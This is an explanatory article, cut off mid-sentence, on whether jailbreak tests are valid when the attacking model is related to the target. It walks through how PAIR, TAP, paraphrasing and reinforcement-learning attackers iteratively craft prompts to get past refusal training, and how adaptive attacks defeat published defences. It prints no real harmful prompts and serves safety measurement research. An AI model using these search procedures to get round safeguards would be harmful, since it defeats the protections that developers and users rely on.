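# Validity of jailbreak tests written by a model related to the one tested

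## How language models write attacks on other language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers search for jailbreaks to measure how safe a model is and to fix the weaknesses they find, and since 2022 they have used other language models to write much of the test material. The model that writes the prompts often shares a developer or a base model with the model being tested, and in some studies one model does both jobs. Such a test may make the tested model look safer or more vulnerable than it is, depending first on how the prompts are produced.

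After a model learns to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it to decline certain requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers human raters prefer. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for GPT-4, this required experts from many fields to write prompts by hand to expose the model's failures. But no set of training examples covers every wording, so a model may decline a plainly worded request and answer it in full when it appears inside a story.

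In an automated test, the attacker is the language model that writes or rewrites the prompts, and the target is the model or system under test. The judge, which may be a model, a program or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test suite, defines the task as finding, for a given goal G, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the target's answer to P.

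The judge has to test whether the response meets the attack's goal. As a harmless example, suppose a developer had trained its model to refuse to give instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. A prompt would count as a jailbreak if it got the model to give those instructions, but not if it got only a friendly history of paper, however willing the answer sounded. The attack success rate is the share of goals on which the judge records a success.

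### The first model-written tests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) founded the method of using one language model to generate attacks on another. The team searched for questions that made a chatbot reply offensively, in three stages: one language model generates questions, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the offensive answers. All three models came from the same family. The target was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, with a hand-written preamble that steered it into dialogue. The attacker was also Gopher, under a different preamble, and the classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher that the team had fine-tuned on a dataset of adversarial dialogues. Because the target was a pretrained model without refusal training, these attacks were not jailbreaks in the strict sense.

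The team compared four ways of producing questions. The simplest sampled half a million questions from a one-line prompt that opened a list of questions to ask someone, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The second method put some of these questions back into the prompt as examples, favoring those that had worked, and the third fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions. The fourth trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the classifier's output. At its most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but the questions were much less varied. Training had converged on a single successful pattern, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

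Perez and colleagues also described a weakness that is relevant to related models. Language models pick up biases from their training data, and these limit both the attacker and the classifier. An attacker that seldom writes about a subject will seldom test it. To compensate, the researchers generated many questions and used prompts aimed at particular subjects. They also compared the model-written questions with questions written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% for the simplest model method and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. The researchers took this as a sign that people and models find different failures.

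### PAIR: revising a prompt in the light of the answer

In the simplest of those methods, the attacker writes without seeing the target's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which feeds the replies back to the attacker. PAIR needs no access to the target's internals, only the ability to send prompts and read answers. With the paper aeroplane as the forbidden request, it runs as follows.

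1. The tester writes the goal into the attacker's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The same instruction describes the task, fixes an output format and gives examples of possible revisions with explanations of why they might work.
2. The attacker writes a first candidate prompt, along with a short assessment of how it improves on what came before.
3. The candidate goes to the target, which answers. The target receives only this one prompt, with none of the earlier exchanges. Suppose it declines to discuss aeroplanes.
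4. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. Here it returns 0.
5. The program adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new candidate. It might now set the request in a classroom scene in which a teacher shows pupils what to do with a sheet of paper.
6. The cycle stops at the first score of 1, or when the permitted number of rounds runs out.

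PAIR runs N of these conversations, called streams, in parallel, each for at most K rounds, so the target receives at most N × K queries for one goal. Chao and colleagues chose N = 30 and K = 3, or at most 90 queries. They preferred many short streams to fewer long ones because a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, and later rounds added less and less. Performance dropped beyond 50 rounds, as the attacker fell into a loop.

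Each stream starts from one of three instruction templates, built around role-playing, logical appeal or the endorsement of an authority. The role-playing template alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks recorded against Vicuna, an open chat model. In a separate comparison on Vicuna, the full instruction succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 87% without the written assessment and 76% without the examples. A good part of the attacker's apparent skill therefore comes from the people who wrote its instructions.

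Using Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as the attacker, PAIR found jailbreaks for 88 of 100 goals against Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro, 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Changing the attacker changed the result against Vicuna. Those targets have long been superseded, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the method spread because it needed few queries. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average, compared with about 256,000 for GCG, an earlier attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens.

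### TAP: branching and pruning

Two months after PAIR, Mehrotra and colleagues published Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which expands PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes b variants of every remaining prompt, where b is the branching factor. A second model, the evaluator, removes variants no longer aimed at the goal. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, the program keeps only the w highest-scoring prompts, with their conversation histories, where w is the width. The search stops after at most d rounds, where d is the depth. PAIR is the special case in which b = 1 and nothing is pruned.

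The first pruning step removes variants that have drifted from the original request, since sending them to the target would waste queries. If the forbidden request is how to fold a paper aeroplane, a variant that asks how a bored pupil folds one is kept, but a variant that asks why paper aeroplanes stall is removed. The second pruning step keeps the tree from growing exponentially.

An invented tree with b = 3, w = 2 and d = 3 shows how the queries add up.

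| Round | Prompts written | Removed as off topic | Sent to the target | Scores | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4, 7, 10 | search ends |

The attacker wrote 15 prompts, and the target received nine of them: two in round 1, four in round 2 and three in round 3. The off-topic check removed four, and the other two were not sent because the third answer in round 3 scored 10. If no answer in that round had scored 10, the target would have received all five of its on-topic prompts, for a total of 11. Without the pruning by score after round 2, all four prompts would have remained and the attacker would have written 12 variants in round 3 instead of 6.

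Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP with b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. These settings allow at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries per goal, though most searches ended far earlier. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR, with the same attacker and evaluator, succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, even though the team ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. Without the off-topic check, the success rate was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. Off-topic prompts used up queries, and they could also fill the ten places that TAP keeps after each round and push out on-topic prompts.

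PAIR and TAP have remained standard. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, uses them alongside PAP, which rewords requests with persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. With the same number of queries, PAIR and TAP did better overall, but PAP and Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) starts from TAP and varies the persona behind the prompts. It treats TAP as a beam search, which carries forward only a fixed number of the best candidates. So a result from 2025 or 2026 may well rest on a 2023 search procedure, with newer models as attacker, target and judge.

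### Rewriting a list once

One-shot paraphrasing omits the loop and needs far fewer model calls. The tester asks a language model to reword each request in a list, saves the output and sends each rewording to the target once. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request and changes its form, so "how do I fold a paper aeroplane" might become a question about creasing a sheet so that it glides. A list of 100 requests takes 100 queries per target, and the same rewordings can be sent to any number of targets. In their survey of attacks for *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues list rephrasing harmful requests among the established uses of a helper model.

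Mehrotra and colleagues used a similar operation for a different purpose, to get new requests for testing TAP. They had an uncensored version of Vicuna generate variants of an existing list, which gave 123 new requests, and TAP then used these as the goals of its attacks. A study can thus use a model-written list either as the attacks themselves or as goals for a search that looks for attacks. When the list supplies the attacks, the success rate measures how often the rewording alone gets past the target's refusal training, whereas with goals it also depends on the search.

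### Training an attacker

PAIR and TAP do not change the attacker's weights, so whatever the attacker gains from the exchange is lost when the conversation ends. The reinforcement-learning method of 2022 did change the weights, and a stronger version of it now exists. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that had itself gone through safety training.

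For each adversarial goal, Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, writes specific instances of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and a marking scheme for the answers. Combinations of these gave 36,220 training prompts. In training, Qwen3-8B receives one of the prompts and writes an attack, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer using the marking scheme. In the configuration that worked best, a successful attack earned a reward of 1, a well-formed but unsuccessful attack 0, and an unreadable output −0.2. Group Relative Policy Optimization then adjusts Qwen3-8B's weights to favour outputs that earned more than others for the same prompt.

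On goals used in training, the best attacker succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 33.89% for the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same detailed prompts. On goals kept out of training, the rates were 29.35% and 20.87%. The second comparison is more informative because it used separate programmatic detectors, while the first used the same marking schemes that had supplied the reward. For some of the unfamiliar goals, success peaked before training ended, which may mean the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

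In this design, Qwen3-8B was the attacker, and in some runs an untrained copy of it was also the target, the judge or both. Letting the target judge its own answers during training generally produced better attackers than using Qwen3-8B as a fixed judge. Other developers train attackers to use on their own products, as OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a fixed list of prompts that the tester runs without changing them in response to the target. One-shot paraphrases are static from the start. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or its known defences. A prompt's text does not show which kind of attack it belongs to, because the difference lies in how the tester uses the prompt against the target. A prompt that PAIR found through several revisions against one model becomes static when someone saves it and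 runs it on another.

*JailbreakBench* keeps such saved prompts in a public repository so that researchers can repeat one another's tests. Its results also show how much a fixed prompt's success depends on when it is used. A popular human-written template succeeded on 90% of goals against Vicuna but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it. They also replayed PAIR's prompts, which had succeeded on 69% of goals against undefended Vicuna, against Vicuna protected by SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of the prompt. The success rate fell to 55%. They note that a replay gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in the worst case, because nobody adjusted the prompts to the defence.

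Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Two of the defences guard against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that the model processes for its user. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised prompt, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. The study did not examine related models, but it shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed list is very little evidence of how a defence will fare against an attacker who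 can try again.

Nasr and colleagues also use "adaptive" more strictly than most, counting an attack only if it takes account of the defence's design and has a large budget. They class an off-the-shelf run of TAP with few queries as inadequate. PAIR and TAP are adaptive in the wider sense, because they base every revision of a prompt on the target's answer. The strict sense is appropriate for claims that a system withstands determined attackers, but the wider sense is enough for asking whether a target's answers influenced the prompts it received.

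Adaptive search also appears to have an advantage at modest query budgets. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Wei, Chen and colleagues report that their evolutionary search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while template attacks with the same query budget found 18. The count includes failures other than jailbreaks, such as reward hacking, and the team was testing its own method, so the evidence that adaptive search does better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it does.

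### What the attacker's identity and the target's answers can affect

An attacker model related to the target can influence a test's result only at the steps where its own habits shape the prompts. The target's answers can correct those habits only at the steps where the attacker receives them. Attack methods differ sharply in where each of these happens.

| Method | What the attacker's identity affects | What the target's answers affect |
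|---|---|---|
| One-shot paraphrasing | The wording of every prompt | Nothing |
| PAIR | The first prompt of each stream, the use made of each refusal, every revision | Revisions from the second round on; when the stream stops |
| TAP | The same, and how far the variants differ from one another | Revisions from the second round on; which branches survive; when the search stops |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | The habits from which training starts | The attacker's weights, if the tested model was also the training target; otherwise nothing |
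| Saved prompts from an earlier search | Everything it affected in that search | Nothing; the earlier target's answers shaped the prompts |

The choice of attacker also determines whether there is a usable prompt at all, since a safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks and a weak one may break the output format that the program expects. The attacker uses the judge's scores to decide what to revise, and TAP uses them to decide which branches to delete, so a mistaken score misdirects the search as well as distorting the final count.

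PAIR's default settings allow a rough estimate of the share of prompts the attacker writes without feedback from the target. Each stream has at most three prompts, and the attacker writes the first before the target has answered anything, so at least a third of the prompts are written without feedback. Streams succeed most often on the first or second query, so these opening prompts account for much of the measured success rate. In TAP, the attacker lacks feedback only in the first round, which has at most four prompts with the published settings. TAP's searches against GPT-4 Turbo averaged 22.5 queries, so the attacker wrote more than four fifths of the prompts after the target had begun to answer.

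## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

A jailbreak test is valid if its attack success rate supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same rate can be good evidence for one conclusion and nearly useless for another. The choice of attacker affects the prompts, but whether that makes the test invalid depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 100 requests, including one for help folding a paper aeroplane. An attacker model rewords each request, the developer sends each rewording once, and six succeed. The developer could make the existence claim that the model has a weakness, meaning that some input gets it to give help it should refuse. A frequency claim would go further and state how often some population of attackers would succeed, here perhaps 6% of the time. If 12 of the rewordings succeeded against a rival model, the developer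 might also make the comparative claim that its own model is safer.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

One instance is enough to prove an existence claim. If the target gave correct folding instructions in reply to a prompt, then a prompt that gets those instructions exists, whether a copy of the target, an unrelated model, or a person wrote it.

To confirm that a jailbreak worked, the tester must read the answer and check that it contains the forbidden help and that the model should have refused the original request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that worked once may fail on the next nine tries. One success still proves that the weakness exists, and repeating the prompt shows how reliably it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises many of the conclusions that researchers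 draw from attack success rates, but it exempts the use of an attack to show that a weakness exists, which it calls a type of "existence proof".

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose none of the 100 rewordings had worked. If the attacker's true success rate on requests of this kind were 3%, all 100 would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The developer could therefore claim with reasonable confidence that this attacker's rate is below about 3%. A longer list of failures would lower that figure, but no list would put a limit on a different attacker's success rate.

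An attack success rate measures how a model fares only against the attacker used in the test, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, illustrate. These tests concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release, describes attacks by Shade, an adaptive tool from the security company Gray Swan, on the model as it operated a computer. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, no attack succeeded, even when Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger attacker. The system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that against Opus 4.5 in the same setting, the new attacker succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts and reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.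 The earlier 0% was correct for the old attacker, and Anthropic still reports it.

### Why transferred attacks give a lower bound

Testers often run prompts that someone developed against another model. The success rate of these transferred attacks is a lower bound on the worst case, which is what the best attacker within the rules of the test could achieve. To see why, take one goal and call the set of saved prompts S and the set of all prompts that the rules allow A. Every prompt in S also belongs to A. If some prompt in S works, then some prompt in A works, but a prompt outside S may succeed where all of S fails. The inequality survives averaging over goals:

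share of goals on which some prompt in S works ≤ share of goals on which some prompt in A works

If saved prompts succeed on two goals out of five, an attacker who can also write new prompts can start with the saved ones and meet at least two goals, possibly all five. More generally, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that when a goal counts as met if any one option works, the success rate tends to rise with the number of options.

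The bound holds only if the recorded successes are real and the target, its safeguards and the goals stay the same. It can also be very loose, as Nasr and colleagues found when they compared static attacks with adapted ones.

One test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 used transferred attacks. Shade's attacks on coding tasks had been optimised against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran them on Opus 5. When Opus 5 used extended thinking and had no added safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. An attacker that had optimised against Opus 5 itself could have repeated those attacks and added others, so 13 is the minimum number of scenarios in which it could have succeeded.

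An attack success rate can set a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, but not on what ordinary attackers would achieve, because testers seldom save prompts at random. Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from attacks that expert humans had refined against leading models, keeping a subset that had worked on several of them. Few casual users could write prompts that effective. The success rate on such a list may therefore be too low for the best attacker and too high for a typical one.

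### What quantity the rate estimates

The statement "Attackers succeed 6% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies which attackers, what goals they had and how many tries they got. To make such statements precise, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft borrow the statistical distinction between an estimand, the quantity a researcher wants to know, and an estimate, the number a particular study produces. If 65% of the patients in a clinical trial survive for three years on a new treatment, 65% is the estimate. The estimand is the three-year survival rate among all the patients to whom the researchers want to generalise.

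An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. The team defines its estimand through a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criterion, s, settles for any request and response whether the response counts as a failure of safety. It is an ideal, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's policy, and the judge in an actual test only approximates it.
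- The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes what attackers ask for. The test's list of requests should be a fair sample of it.
- The conditions, 𝒞, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether it develops its prompts on the target or on some other model.

Together these determine the attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, where the target L answers each request P once, α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟. More elaborate attacks alter the prompt, the target's settings or the number of responses, which changes the expression inside the brackets.

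The attacker model is one of the conditions under which an attack success rate holds. A study that uses a single attacker model estimates how often people with that model, the same instructions and the same budget would succeed. Testing more goals makes this estimate more precise, but it still applies only to those people. To extend the result to human experts or to people using another model, the tester needs a separate reason to think those groups would succeed about as often.

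### One attempt or many

The number of attempts affects an attack success rate more than most other conditions do. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A tester who allows one attempt per goal and a tester who allows 50 could therefore truthfully report 2% and 64% for the same model and attacker.

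Real attempts are not independent in this way, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. Anthropic's system card charts Gray Swan's measurements of success on the ART benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes a chart of these results from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. With extended thinking, the success rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures. These are not pure jailbreak rates, because the chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks" and one version of the benchmark mixes injections with jailbreaks.

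The table compares them with the formula's predictions. The last column comes from an invented population of goals. No attempt succeeds on 37% of them, and each attempt on the other 63% has about a 7.5% chance of success.

| Attempts | Independent, 2% each | Independent, 4.7% each | Published for Opus 4.5 | Invented mixture of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
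| 50 | 64% | 91% | not reported | 62% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The published figure is 36 percentage points lower, probably in large part because some goals are much harder than others. After the easy goals have been achieved, further attempts are mostly on goals that rarely succeed. The invented mixture reproduces the published figures closely, but that does not prove that 37% of the goals were out of reach. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, and so might attempts that were similar and therefore failed together. Testers cannot calculate a 100-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate, so they have to run the attempts.

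Similarity between attempts is a particular concern when a model writes the attacks. If the model has settled on a single pattern, as the most aggressively trained attacker in Perez and colleagues' study did, 100 of its questions cover far less than 100 different ideas would.

An attack success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding test of Opus 5, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, or 32.5%. The first rate is the chance that a single attempt at a random scenario succeeds, and the second is the share of scenarios broken by an attacker who can try 200 times.

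### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues built their framework mainly for comparisons. They argue against taking a lower attack success rate as proof that a model is safer.

1. A difference between two rates is a fact about the prompts that the testers ran. "Model A is safer than model B" is a claim about attacks and goals beyond those prompts.
2. The claim therefore concerns the two estimands, and the rates are only evidence about them.
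3. If the estimands are different kinds of quantity, even perfect knowledge of both would not support the claim. In a clinical trial, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The team calls this requirement conceptual coherence.
4. If the estimands are comparable but a test measures one of them with a systematic error, the difference may come from the measurement. A larger sample does not help, because it reduces only random error. This second requirement is measurement validity.
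5. A comparison of rates is meaningful when it meets both requirements.

Their main case of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies only the settings that control how the target samples words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the gradient-based attack GCG. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The two rates therefore measure different things, since a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392.

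To find out what the settings themselves contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

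Chouldechova and colleagues then tested plain repetition on the baseline requests from a larger study. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries for each request, and compared them with sending the unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova's team sent each of them 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but if a sophisticated method cannot clearly beat repetition with the same number of tries, the results do not show that its sophistication helps.

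Attack success rates can be measured badly even when they are meant to estimate the same quantity. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities, and took this as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 break OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, but didn't ask it to do so. Errors by the judge can also distort the results. In a constructed example, two models with the same true rate of 50% receive expected scores of 46% and 60% because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

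Incoherent comparisons also reach people who choose products. VentureBeat attributed the success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to Shade's attacks on coding tasks, but in Anthropic's system card, Shade's success rate on coding was at most 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200. The article's table also put the 4.7% beside 89% for GPT-5, which other testers measured with other attacks. The article warns that differences in method make direct comparison difficult, but Opus 4.5 will appear nearly twenty times safer than GPT-5 to a reader who looks only at the table.

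### Standardised tests and large differences

*JailbreakBench* tries to address these problems by standardising the test, giving every researcher the same goals and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even a fully standardised test can mislead if the judge errs more often on one model than on another. A fair test also doesn't always need an identical procedure. For example, a fair test of a system that serves English and French speakers has to use different prompts in each language. Adaptive attacks similarly send different prompts to different targets under the same rules.

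A better objection is that the two requirements would rule out sound conclusions along with bad ones. No tester knows the true distribution of attackers' goals, and no judge is equally accurate on every model, so hardly any pair of published rates would strictly meet the requirements. Yet if two models were tested with the same goals, attacker and budget, and one complied with 82% of requests and the other with 2%, it would be unreasonable to conclude nothing. If the models were equally vulnerable and judging alone produced that gap, the judge's error rates on them would have to differ by 80 points, and a tester would notice that after reading a few dozen answers.

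The objection holds for wide gaps between models tested under the same rules, at least for the attacker that the testers used. Chouldechova and colleagues present their two requirements as jointly sufficient, so a small flaw in measurement weakens a comparison without refuting it. But the objection does not hold for gaps of a few points, which small differences in judging could produce, or for comparisons between different estimands, even when the gap is as wide as 89% against 31%.

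Attack success rates may not be comparable even when every model receives the same prompts. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced ART with a newer benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections from a competition in which people attacked leading models. The chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic cautions that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because that model was in the competition. Some of the prompts may therefore have been direct attacks on Gemini but transferred attacks on the other models.

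### What kinship between attacker and target threatens

A verified jailbreak proves that the target model has a weakness, even if the target wrote the prompt itself. But the attacker's relation to the target may affect which weaknesses it finds. An attacker that shares the target's habits might overlook some that an unrelated attacker would test immediately. A failed search by a related attacker is therefore no evidence that unrelated attackers would fail.

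A claim about how often attacks succeed may be wrong if the population of attackers includes people who do not use a model related to the target, as almost any realistic population does. The success rate from a self-attack, in which a model attacks itself, is a fair estimate for users who ask a chatbot to write attacks on itself. It could be too high or too low for human experts or users of another company's model.

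Comparisons between targets are the most vulnerable to bias from a related attacker. Suppose a tester uses one developer's model to attack two targets, one from the same developer and one from a competitor, with the same goals, budget and judge. The gap between the scores will reflect both the targets' safety and their relation to the attacker, unless that relation has no effect on success. Giving each target an attacker from its own model family would make the relations more similar, but the two attackers might then differ in skill.

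## What sharing a family means, and how to isolate its effect

To tell whether a related attacker has distorted a test, the tester has to know how the attacker and the target are related, and what success rate an equally skilled but unrelated attacker would have had. Neither is easy to establish. People use "family" both for two copies of one model and for models that share only a brand name, and attackers differ in skill whether or not they are related to the target.

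### Degrees of kinship

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model by setting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Later training adjusts those weights. Two models may have the same weights, come from the same base model, or only have learned from some of the same text. The table lists relations roughly from closest to most distant.

| Relation | What attacker and target share | Example |
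|---|---|---|
| Same session | Weights, instructions and the conversation so far | A chatbot rewords a request and then answers it in the same chat |
| Same model, new session | Weights | Gopher questioning Gopher in the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues |
| Same base, different later training | The weights from which later training began | NVIDIA's trained Qwen3-8B attacker and an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B |
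| Another size | Developer, and usually much of the data and training method | Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B |
| Earlier or later version | Developer, much of the data, possibly the base model | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| One trained on the other's outputs | Habits of wording and answering, passed on through text | ChatGPT and Vicuna |
| Shared data only | Overlapping text, mostly from the web | Mixtral and Vicuna |

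Having a model write a jailbreak and then answer it in the same session is a poor test of the jailbreak. By the time the model answers the disguised request, the conversation already contains the goal in plain words, and perhaps the reasons for choosing that disguise. The model may refuse only because of those earlier messages, and not because it recognized the disguised request as harmful. PAIR avoids this problem, even when one model plays both attacker and target, because the target receives only the finished prompt.

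The order is only approximate. Models of different sizes usually share no weights, but they may decline the same requests in the same words if their developer used the same examples to train both to refuse. Two models with a common base may behave very differently if only one has had refusal training. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide, because a developer may continue training an existing model or start from a new base, and outsiders often can't tell which.

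Few pairs of large language models are completely unrelated. Chao and colleagues suggest that PAIR's prompts carry over between models partly because developers generally train on similar datasets. In the table, "unrelated" therefore has to mean that two models have no known connection beyond similar training data.

### The case of Vicuna

Vicuna, the target in many early jailbreak experiments, is related to both Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its developers started from a Llama base model and taught it to hold a conversation by fine-tuning it on conversations between people and ChatGPT. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) cites Vicuna in connection with training one model on text that another generated.

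Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on Vicuna and on two models related to it in different ways. The version of Vicuna they attacked descends from Llama 2, and they also attacked Llama 2's official chat version and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. PAIR's success rate was 88% against Vicuna, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 4% against Llama 2. Sorting the models by their base would therefore put the highest and lowest of these three results in the same family.

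Chao and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to Meta's extensive safety training, which Vicuna did not inherit. Llama 2 also had 7 billion parameters to Vicuna's 13 billion, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 84 percentage points. Sharing a base model evidently does not guarantee similar robustness. These figures do not show whether the two models share weaknesses, because Llama 2 was jailbroken on only four goals, which leaves very little to compare.

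Whether GPT-3.5 counts as a related attacker for Vicuna depends on why the tester thinks a shared family matters. If a model is better at recognizing jailbreak prompts in a style it has learned, the relevant connection is Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations. If a model's weaknesses come from pretraining, Llama 2 is the closer relative. Studies should record each relation separately, because the labels "same family" and "different family" don't distinguish these possibilities.

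Even a careful tester will miss some connections between models. Companies seldom publish a full account of their training data, and web pages now contain a good deal of chatbot output that later models may be trained on unintentionally. Retraining, by contrast, can make a model less similar to those it is related to. NVIDIA's attacker began as an exact copy of one of its targets, but reinforcement learning then rewarded it for writing in whatever way worked.

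### Measuring similarity instead of naming a family

If the label is unreliable, a tester can measure how similar two models are by comparing their outputs on the same inputs. Goel and colleagues call this functional similarity and distinguish it from similarity in weights or internal activations. Measuring it requires no access to a model's internals, so it also works for commercial models that outsiders can only query.

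Raw agreement is a poor measure. Two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly will agree often even if they have nothing in common, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It counts the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and compares this with the share that chance would produce:

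c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they were both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, k would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Their agreement would then be 44% of the way from chance to perfect.

Goel and colleagues found two faults in error consistency. It treats two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers are different, so two models that are always wrong in different ways score a perfect 1. It also ignores confidence, because it compares only top answers. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% has a different top answer from one that gives them 51% and 49%, even though the two models are almost identical.

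Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the shape of the formula and changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option, adding up the products, and then averaging over the test. Chance agreement becomes

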